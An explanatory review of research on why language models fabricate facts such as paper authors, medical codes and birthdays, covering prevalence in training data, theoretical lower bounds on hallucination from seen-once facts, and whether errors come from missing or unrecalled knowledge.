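error score = (H + U) / (M + H + U).

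Suppose a paper has five authors and the model gives five names, three of them correct. Then M is 3, H and U are both 2, and the score is 4/7, or 0.57. A perfect list scores 0 and a list with no correct name scores 1. The score counts omissions as well as false names, so Zhong and colleagues also calculated the share of the model's names that were false, which followed the same trend.

For papers with 0 to 2 citations, the error score was above 0.98 in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows six of the 13 bins. Its last two columns come from a multiple-choice test of GPT-4o.

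| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | False names, as share of names given | Multiple choice, random teams | Multiple choice, one collaborator swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% | 79% | 53% |
| 9–16 | 12.0% | 95% | 89% | 61% |
| 65–128 | 6.4% | 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 257–512 | 1.0% | 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58% | 98% | 87% |
| Over 4,096 | 0.01% | 24% | 100% | 95% |

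A regression that also controlled for the number of authors, title length, year and field gave a similar result. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by 34% to 36%. For example, an error rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and cutting those odds by 35% leaves 5.85 to 1, an error rate of 85%. This reduction is an average, and the improvement is uneven. The share of false names falls only from 98% to 90% between the least cited papers and those with around 100 citations, and nearly all of the improvement comes after that.

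Most papers fall on the flat part of the curve. Weighting each bin's share of false names by its share of papers gives an average of about 95%. If someone asked one of these models who wrote a paper chosen at random from the 1.92 million, nearly all the names in the reply would be false.

For the multiple-choice test, Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-4o the correct list of authors alongside three false lists of the same length, drawn at random from the same field. The scores in the table are corrected for guessing, so random guessing would score 0%, not 25%. Even for the least cited papers, GPT-4o scored 79%, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided. Zhong and colleagues conclude that in most of these failures, the model has stored the information but fails to retrieve it.

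That conclusion may be too strong, because a model can sometimes pick the right list without knowing the paper. Real co-authors often share a country or a specialty, unlike randomly chosen names. In a harder version of the test, each false list kept the first author and replaced one other name with a real collaborator of that author. The score for the least cited papers then fell to 53%. Even in this version, if each false list replaces a different name, every true name appears in three of the four lists, and a model could find the correct list by choosing the most common name at each position. GPT-4o probably has some partial knowledge of obscure papers, but these scores are likely to overstate it.

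Zhong and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, at the end of the question, before the models had produced any names. A linear model using only this activity accounted for about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the paper's citation count. The wording of the title accounted for only 13%, so the activity seems to reflect familiarity with the particular paper more than the popularity of its topic.

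The researchers then altered this activity while the models answered questions about 50 papers they normally handled well, shifting it towards the pattern typical of papers they got wrong. The error score rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Random shifts of the same size raised it less, to at most 48% in Qwen and 52% in Mistral, so the signal is connected with the errors. Shifting the activity the other way did not help the models recall authors they had failed to name.

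All the error scores come from a prompt that required a list of names and gave no option to decline. They show how often the models lacked the answer, not how often they would give a false one if they could decline. In ordinary use, prevalence could have a much weaker effect on fabrication if models declined more often when asked about obscure papers, or a stronger one if they declined mainly when asked about papers they knew.

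### How much of a subject's rate is its mix of rare and common facts?

A difference in the mix of questions can by itself produce a large gap between subjects. Suppose that in each of two fields, 24% of the names are false for the most cited papers and 98% for the least cited, as in the table. If half the questions in the first field are about the most cited papers and the rest are about the least cited, 61% of the names will be false. If only a tenth of the questions in the second field are about the most cited papers and the rest are about the least cited, 91% will be false. The fields differ by 30 percentage points although the model is equally good at both.

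The mix would matter much less if people's questions covered each field's whole literature evenly. About 96% of papers have 128 citations or fewer, and for these the share of false names stays between 90% and 98%. Even if all of a field's papers had around 100 citations, its share of false names would be only about 8 percentage points lower than that of a field whose papers had almost none.

Zhong and colleagues drew nearly equal numbers of papers from each bin in each field, so their sample shows how the fields differ when the mix of bins is about the same. GPT-4o's average error score still ranged from 0.85 in physics to 0.97 in materials science. The other two models' scores followed a similar order, with materials science and chemistry worst and computer science and physics best.

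Zhong and colleagues nevertheless report that unmeasured differences between fields account for only about 2% of the variance that remains after allowing for citations and the other factors. This is compatible with a 12-point gap between fields, because scores vary much more from paper to paper within a field. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation within a field is about 0.24, whereas the standard deviation of the eight field averages is about 0.04. The variance between fields is therefore only 2% to 3% of the total, because (0.04/0.24)² is about 0.03. A paper's field is of little use for predicting whether a model will get that paper right, but it is more useful for predicting the average over hundreds of papers, which is what a comparison between subjects measures.

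Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in prevalence that citation counts miss. In the full collection, GPT-4o does best in physics and worst in materials science, although papers in the two fields have almost the same average number of citations (25 and 26). Zhong and colleagues suggest that materials science has a smaller presence online than computer science, much as Naser suggested for structural engineering and AI research. If so, a materials science paper with 100 citations appears less often in training data than a computer science paper with the same number, so matching the two fields on citations does not remove the difference in prevalence. Neither Naser nor Zhong and colleagues measured prevalence by field.

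### Tasks where prevalence predicts little

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.039) between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. The researchers marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of numbered medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist. Abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), were among the phrases for which the models invented the most codes.

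This is weaker evidence against the role of prevalence than it looks. The researchers counted how often the concepts appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in training data, and used software from Emtelligent, the company where they work. Doctors can write "MCV" in many notes without including its SNOMED number, so the abbreviation may be common even if it rarely appears with the number. The result of Kandpal and colleagues suggests that what matters is how often the two appear together. Invented codes were slightly more common for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), which Born and colleagues attribute to general codes being more common in training data.

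The statistic may also understate the relation. Born and colleagues appear to have used raw frequencies, whereas Mallen and colleagues used logarithms and Zhong and colleagues used ranks. When a few concepts are extremely common and most are rare, a correlation based on raw counts can be close to zero even if the error rate falls steadily each time frequency doubles.

It also covers only codes that do not exist. A real code for the wrong concept is a false specific too, and such errors were more common. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the phrases, a non-existent code for 14%, and a real but wrong code for the remaining 41% or so.

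Even so, the blood-test result shows that familiarity with a subject can do little to prevent errors when the answer has to be exact. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits by a fixed rule. Most of the invented codes that broke the format failed this check, and one wrong digit anywhere in the code is enough to cause that. A model can have seen thousands of discussions of red blood cells and still be unable to reproduce the code.

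In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of error, choosing the wrong one of two similar people. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning.

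Every model setting had a lower error rate on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, for example, erred on 17% of these questions and 34% of the rest. If models simply favoured names that appeared more often in their training data, they would have made more errors on these questions. Hu and colleagues scored fame from the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page.

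The models' errors do not lean towards well-known names. This rules out a simple preference for famous names as the main cause, but it may not be evidence against an effect of prevalence in the training data. To reject the wrong scientist, a model has to know that the deciding fact excludes that person, and it is more likely to know this about someone famous. The result therefore fits the idea that models have learned more about well-known people.

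Many of the errors were not due to missing facts, which counts against an explanation based only on how often facts appear in training data. Hu and colleagues also asked the models directly about the deciding fact for each scientist. Depending on the model and setting, between 36% and 80% of the wrong choices involved pairs for which the model had answered both questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model erred on more than 3.4% of the questions. The models could therefore compare profiles they were given, but they often failed to apply facts they could state when asked. Hu and colleagues suspect that a common association, such as that between a scientist and a prize, overrides the deciding fact. They did not measure how often such associations occur in training data.

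In other forced choices, popularity does pull models towards the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose the more popular option in multiple-choice questions. In one family of models, the version with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with half a billion, but no less biased. Hu and colleagues may have reduced this bias by using pairs of similar scientists and a fact that settles the question.

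When a request is open-ended, a model's statements about popular subjects can be supported by sources less often than its statements about obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to state everything they could about 500 randomly chosen subjects, then checked a sample of the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects, but the share of its statements that the sources supported fell from 69% for the least popular subjects to 62% for the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, both coverage and the share of supported statements rose with popularity.

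A model asked for everything about a famous person may go beyond the well-known facts and give details that few documents mention. The checking method may also overstate fabrication about famous subjects. Giordano and Razniewski used up to 20 web documents per subject, which contained on average only 41% of the information in a set of 200. Because there is more to say about a famous subject, the 20 documents are more likely to omit a true statement about it, which then counts as unsupported.

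### How far each measure of prevalence can be trusted

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared Wikipedia page views with how often a subject is mentioned in training data. They searched all 7.4 trillion tokens of the open OLMo models' training data for people, places, organisations, artworks and products. From a random sample of 5,000 of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. The rank correlation between page views and mentions was 0.76, which they describe as strong.

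Most of that figure comes from the choice of two extreme groups. If page views only sorted every item into the right group, with no information about the order within each, the rank correlation would already be 0.75. The correlation was 0.41 within the common group and 0.10 within the rare group. Page views can therefore separate famous people from obscure ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking obscure people. The nearly flat accuracy among PopQA's least popular questions may mean only that page views no longer reflect prevalence there.

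Page views are also a better proxy for prevalence in some subjects than in others. Within the common group, the correlation was 0.70 for places and 0.16 for artworks. A study that matches geography and art questions on page views could therefore leave large differences in prevalence between them.

Citation counts have a similar weakness. Zhong and colleagues tested them by searching two open collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author's full name. In the larger collection, the average number of matches rose from 0.02 for papers with 0 to 2 citations to 661 for those with more than 4,096. But the median was zero in every citation range except the highest, so a minority of papers with many matches produced the rise. The researchers also counted Google results, leaving out the highest fifth in each range. Those counts stayed at about 3 for papers with up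 to 128 citations and then climbed to 282. Both checks support using citation counts to identify very famous papers, but they give much less support for using them on the other 96% of the literature.

A paper with a count of zero may still have been in the training data. The search required an exact match, and capitalising each word of the title cut the average count for the most cited papers from 661 to 18. The search would also miss many reference lists, which often give only authors' initials. Among obscure papers, citations may therefore follow prevalence in the training data more closely than the search could detect, which would fit the small fall in errors across those bins.

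Counting documents in the training data avoids these problems, but only if researchers count documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning either one correlated with accuracy across all questions. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy. Page views also measure the fame of only one thing, so they don't show whether a fact about a famous person is obscure.

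When a model's commercial training data is secret, an open text collection can substitute for it fairly well, at least for trivia questions. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same questions in five text collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

Comparing authors within a single paper holds citation count, title and field constant. Among papers for which GPT-4o named at least one author correctly, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71%. Shortened references often keep the first author's name and replace the rest with "et al.", so the first author's name probably appears alongside the title more often than the others. The last author, who in many sciences is the senior and better-known researcher, had no such advantage. This fits the idea that how often a name appears with the paper matters more than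 the person's fame, although models also write the names in order, so their errors may accumulate down the list.

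## Why would training on true text still produce false statements about rare facts?

Even a language model trained only on true statements would fabricate, so copying errors from web text cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala proved this for base models under simplifying assumptions in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and linked the fabrication rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). If the argument holds, each subject has a minimum fabrication rate, which rises with the share of its facts that appear only once in the training data.

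### From making statements to judging them

Anyone with a model that made only true statements could use it to tell true statements from false ones, by checking which it was likely to produce. Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues express this idea as an inequality.

The argument starts with a set of plausible statements, such as every sentence that gives a date as some person's birthday. Within that set, V is the set of true (valid) statements and E is the set of false ones. The training text contains only statements from V. After training, the model has some probability of producing each statement in either set.

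Next comes an imaginary true-or-false test. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, so they are true, and the other half come at random from E. A simple rule turns the model into a judge: accept a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise reject it. For any base model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

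- err is the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ is the calibration gap. For all the statements that the rule accepts, taken together, it is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often the source text contains one.

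The proof covers each kind of mistake the rule can make. If the rule accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Suppose instead that the rule rejects true statements that make up 10% of the source text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model must also produce statements below the threshold about 10% of the time. Few of these can be true, because there are few true statements and the model produces each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/|E|. So nearly all of that 10% must be false, which is about twice the 5% that the rejected statements add to err_iiv.

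The bound is almost exact for a single birthday that never appears in the training text. One of the 365 possible dates is right and 364 are wrong. With nothing to favour any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

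The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so further training should correct the total. This account fits OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. But Kalai and Vempala note that these tests don't measure calibration over whole statements, which the proof requires and which may be impractical to measure in a real model.

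### Why a model cannot judge a birthday it has not seen

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn to judge the inequality 572 < 120,523 without having seen it, because one rule covers all such cases. No rule determines what Alexa Wilkins, an invented person in their paper, ate for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, so training on a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model infer anyone else's.

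The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) formalizes this. If the answer to a question never appears in the training data, the trained model can't depend on it. The proof can therefore treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training. Any rule derived from the model will then get half the test items on that question wrong on average, even with a larger network or a better architecture.

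The fabrication rate for arbitrary facts therefore depends on how much of a subject is missing from the training text. We cannot count the missing facts directly, but we can estimate their share.

### Estimating the unseen from what appears once

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. That chance is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

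Suppose a training set has 10,000 statements about birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday that appears in no other statement. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is missing from the remaining 9,999. The next statement from the same source is much like the one removed, so it too has about a 20% chance of giving an unseen birthday. A calibrated model imitates its source, so about 20% of its own statements will concern unseen birthdays, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

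This is why Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear exactly once. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, the other 8,000 statements could be about just 80 celebrities, with 100 statements each. Then 2,000 of the 2,080 people, or 96%, would appear only once, but the predicted minimum would still be 20%.

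The bound holds even for a model that remembers every fact after a single reading. Such a model makes errors only about facts that never appeared in its training data, not about those it saw once. The share of facts seen once matters here only as an estimate of how common the unseen facts are.

With at least 99% probability, the full bound for questions with arbitrary answers is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E|min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

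Here sr is the seen-once share, |E|min is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, which leaves out questions and abstentions, also gives a separate lower bound for each type of fact, which lets us compare subjects.

In this hypothetical example, the training text has 100 million statements about film actors' birthdays and 100 million about village councillors' birthdays. For actors, 5% of the statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, compared with 60% for councillors. Each question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers.

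| | Film actors | Village councillors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen-once share | 5% | 60% |
| Deduction for the number of wrong answers | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Deduction for sample size | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Predicted floor, if δ is 0 | 3% | 58% |
| Most that an ideal calibrated learner would get wrong | 5.1% | 60% |

The last row comes from the other half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated model that memorizes all its training text and picks a date at random when the text doesn't give one. A calibrated model could therefore come close to the floor.

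When the seen-once share is small, even a small deduction can eliminate the floor. If δ is 5 percentage points, the councillors' floor falls only to 53%, but the actors' floor disappears. With 10,000 statements per subject instead of 100 million, the deduction for sample size alone would be 90 points, eliminating both floors. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions that person. A test that asked about every councillor once would give more weight to obscure ones, so a model would probably do worse on it.

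The papers give illustrative percentages but do not measure what share of the facts in any real subject appears only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think this share will stay substantial as training sets grow. Developers remove duplicate documents, and in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of the items appears only once, however large the collection becomes.

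### Abstention as a way out

The lower bound on errors applies to a calibrated base model that answers rather than abstains. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never fabricates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Their inequality implies that a model that makes no errors on facts it could not have learned must be badly calibrated. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

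Including abstentions in the pretraining text does not remove the minimum rate of fabrication. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, and people writing about a councillor whose birthday they don't know usually leave it out rather than say they don't know it. Later training can teach a model to abstain more often than people do in writing, but this makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the fabrication that remains after this training to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

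In the birthday example, a model that abstained whenever it had not seen the answer would give no wrong dates for either subject. But it would decline about 5% of questions about actors and 60% of those about councillors, so it would still be much less useful for learning about councillors.

### Spelling, counting and birthdays

Subjects differ in how regular their facts are and how often those facts appear. Kalai and colleagues compare three tasks. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model must have seen each one to know it. Counting the letters in a word follows a simple rule, but many models still get it wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

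Letter counting is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, where a rule exists but the model cannot represent it or has not learned it well. Their clearest example is a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Since it uses only the words "out of", it must give the same answer to both. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how often it has seen each of them.

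A high error rate can have different causes in different subjects. A model may apply a rule badly, as in the bat-and-ball error that Ren and colleagues found, or the fact may be missing from its training text, as with a councillor's birthday. Capital cities are as arbitrary as birthdays, but models seldom get them wrong because the training text repeats them so often.

The theory does not account for false citations, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala expected few papers to appear only once in training data, because authors list their work on personal web pages and CVs, and several indexes list it too. Their argument therefore gives no statistical reason why a base model must invent references. They suggested that models might lack the capacity to store every reference. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues again say that few references should appear only once,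 and suggest that a database of titles represents them better than a neural network does.

Papers may also appear in training text less often than assumed. Zhong and colleagues searched open training text and found no match for most papers, although their search would have missed many mentions.

### How many times a model has to see a fact

The ideal learner in the theorem remembers a fact after reading it once. Real models learn less efficiently. The largest BLOOM model that Kandpal and colleagues tested usually failed even when about ten training documents were relevant. Facts that appear two, five or ten times can therefore add to the error rate, although they do not raise the theoretical floor.

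In a 2024 paper from their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies to measure how much a model can store. They estimated a capacity of about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, because there are 365 possibilities (2^8.5 is about 362). At two bits per parameter, storing it would take a little over four parameters, not counting what the model needs to identify the person.

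By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters could store 200 billion bits, enough for over 20 billion birthdays. The main reason a large model hasn't learned a councillor's birthday is therefore more likely to be too few exposures than lack of space, although the same parameters also have to store grammar, computer code and everything else. Repeated passes over the same document count as exposures, so developers could in principle make a rare fact easier to learn by training on it more often.

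Models also learn facts unevenly over time. Zucchet and colleagues studied this in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), again using invented biographies. The models went through a plateau in which they barely improved at recalling individual facts before they began to learn them. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. The models began to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same stage as they began to recall facts about familiar ones, which suggests that learning to give specific answers does not by itself teach a model to recognize when it doesn't have one.

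### Tests of the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared. They turned film records into short lists (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) and trained very simple models to predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

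The seen-once share alone is a poor predictor of the actual hallucination rate, since a share of 100% did not produce a rate near 100%. This result is still compatible with the theory, because the theory's minimum for the rate is the seen-once share minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relation varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than its magnitude.

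They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the training set. In another experiment, they kept the share of biographies seen once at about 28% and made T5-Small overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Since the share of biographies seen once had not changed, this supports the idea that calibration matters separately from the data.

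The effect of repetition depended on the model. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. All four models are small and old by current standards, and the hallucination rate covers text they wrote freely, not answers to questions about a named person. The test was also not fully independent, because the paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

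### Disputed assumptions

Calibration may matter less than the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under the same basic assumptions, any model that makes statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Suppose that at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true and nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the rest. Any unseen statement the model makes then has at least a 99.9% chance of being false, whether the model spreads its probability over many such statements or favours one.

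Miscalibration therefore prevents fabrication only if it keeps the model from going beyond what it has read, as abstention does. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training set grows, which left open whether enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's result does not weaken as data grows, though they allow that feedback on which outputs are true could reduce hallucination in a model that still makes new statements.

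Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework defines truth by the source text. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia does not contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. In their own experiment, they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and other language models whether the new outputs could be reviews. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. But the judges assessed whether the text read like a review, not whether its claims were true, so a rejection did not necessarily indicate fabrication in the ordinary sense.

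Das and Srivastava cite a more encouraging theoretical result from 2024, in which Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an algorithm given only valid examples can eventually learn to produce new examples that are all valid. But according to Kalai and colleagues, this line of work also shows that a model that goes beyond its training data must either make some errors or leave out part of what it could validly say.

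The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe that models would then have essentially no chance of making a scientific discovery. They propose that some unseen statements fall between known facts and arbitrary falsehoods, and that each of these plausible candidates has a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one in two, a model that draws on these candidates will produce one new truth for every falsehood. If it is one in ten, the model will produce nine falsehoods for each truth. For birthdays, where only one date in 365 is correct, it will produce 364 falsehoods for each truth.

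To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models to predict a material's formula from its elements and properties. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share whose combination of elements appeared only once. With a higher share, the models produced more correct formulas for materials added to the database after the models' training data ended. When the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the same period as the training examples, a higher share increased both correct new formulas and false ones. Training that model on the same examples three or five times removed the relation between one-off examples and correct new formulas and worsened its calibration.

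Kalai and Vempala partly anticipated this objection. They allow for a weaker version of the assumption and note that a model could hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. The same reasoning applies to whole subjects. If a model could correctly guess half of the unseen facts in a subject, a seen-once share of 60% would imply an error rate of about 30%, not 60%. PopQA's questions about countries may be an example, since models can often guess the answer from a name.

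## Is the fact missing from the model, or stored but not recalled?

When a model gives a false answer about an obscure fact, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. For facts from Wikipedia, failed recall now causes most of the largest models' errors, even when the facts come from little-read articles. Models probably still lack many facts that fewer texts mention, such as how a district court ruled or who wrote a rarely cited paper. A model needs more training to learn a missing fact, but it can often recall a stored one by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call thinking.

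### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each model did ten tasks per fact, eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced over 4 million responses.

One fact the researchers test is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To check whether a model encodes a fact like this, they show it the article's text up to where the answer appears and ask it to continue. Chatbots sometimes continue the text without giving the answer, so another version of the task replaces the last sentence with a question. The researchers count the fact as encoded if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on either version. They turn thinking off because a model might otherwise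 work out an answer that it had not stored.

To test recall, the researchers take the passage away and ask four questions. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The model knows the fact only if it gets more than half of its attempts right on all four questions. The combined results put each fact into one of five profiles:

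| Profile | What the model does with the Boardwalk fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72% | 62% | 36% | 1% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but needs thinking to answer all four | 15% | 22% | 9% | under 1% |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but misses at least one question even with thinking | 11% | 12% | 32% | 13% |
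| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage, and misses at least one question even with thinking | 2% | 4% | 23% | 85% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage, but answers all four with thinking | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

In the last case, the model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there.

The grading leaves out replies such as "I don't know", so the profiles do not show how often a model abstained. But such replies were rare, so a model that failed a question had usually given a false answer.

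### Rare facts on Wikipedia

The strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answer without thinking first, they fail to recall 26% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 34% (GPT-5). Increasing model size mainly helps models encode more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, the share of facts that aren't encoded falls from 85% to 23%, while the share that are encoded but can't be recalled rises.

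Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. In other frontier models, the gap in recall often exceeds 25 points.

Multiplying the share of facts Gemini 3 Pro has stored by the share of those it recalls directly gives about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If it recalled stored rare facts as reliably as stored popular ones, the figure for rare facts would be 80%. Failed recall therefore accounts for about 20 points of the 24-point gap.

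In the three smallest Gemma models, rare facts are also much less likely than popular ones to be encoded. Missing facts may therefore still explain much of why accuracy rose so steeply with the number of relevant documents in the older models Kandpal and colleagues studied. The newer result also does not undermine the theoretical argument about unseen facts, because WikiProfile contains only facts that almost certainly appeared in the training text.

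### Reverse questions

Part of the recall gap comes from the strict definition of knowing a fact, which requires correct answers to two direct and two reverse questions. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 83% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asked only direct questions, such as where Oasis played its first gig, would therefore see GPT-5 fail on 17% of these facts, about half the rate that the profiles imply.

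Earlier research had found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. One explanation is that the model stores the link only from A to B. Calderon and colleagues argue against this because the disadvantage disappears in multiple-choice questions, where a model has to recognise the answer, such as a band's name, but not produce it. In that format, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four showed little difference.

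Multiple-choice options can also help a model guess an answer it does not know. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out without knowing anything about Paterson. If reverse questions allow this more often than direct ones, the multiple-choice scores overstate how well models have stored the reverse link.

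### Could the models be guessing?

The encoding test has a similar problem, because a model might complete the passage correctly without having stored the fact. A hundred words about the Manchester music scene make the Boardwalk a much better guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the passage made easy to guess. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the passages correctly, which suggests that the text alone is seldom enough to guess the answer. But a larger model has learned more about Manchester clubs and can make better guesses. Running the same test on facts newer than the model's training data would show how often it guesses correctly.

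Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models a much smaller hint, only the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. In all but the three weakest models, the share corrected was between 40% and 50%, and it did not fall as models grew. A random first token lowered accuracy.

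Even the first token of an answer can make guessing easier. As Sok and colleagues point out, anyone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. To account for this, they paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for probability under the model and used questions where the correct token was not among the model's most likely choices. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model that recognised the correct token in 20% to 33% of cases and picked at random in the rest would get the same result. The models seem to have stored something about many answers they fail to give, but part of the improvement from the hint is probably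 guesswork.

An answer can be stored in a model and still be hard to find. When Sok and colleagues had one model try 36 different first characters and choose the continuation it scored highest, accuracy improved little. The model usually scored its own wrong answer higher than the right one.

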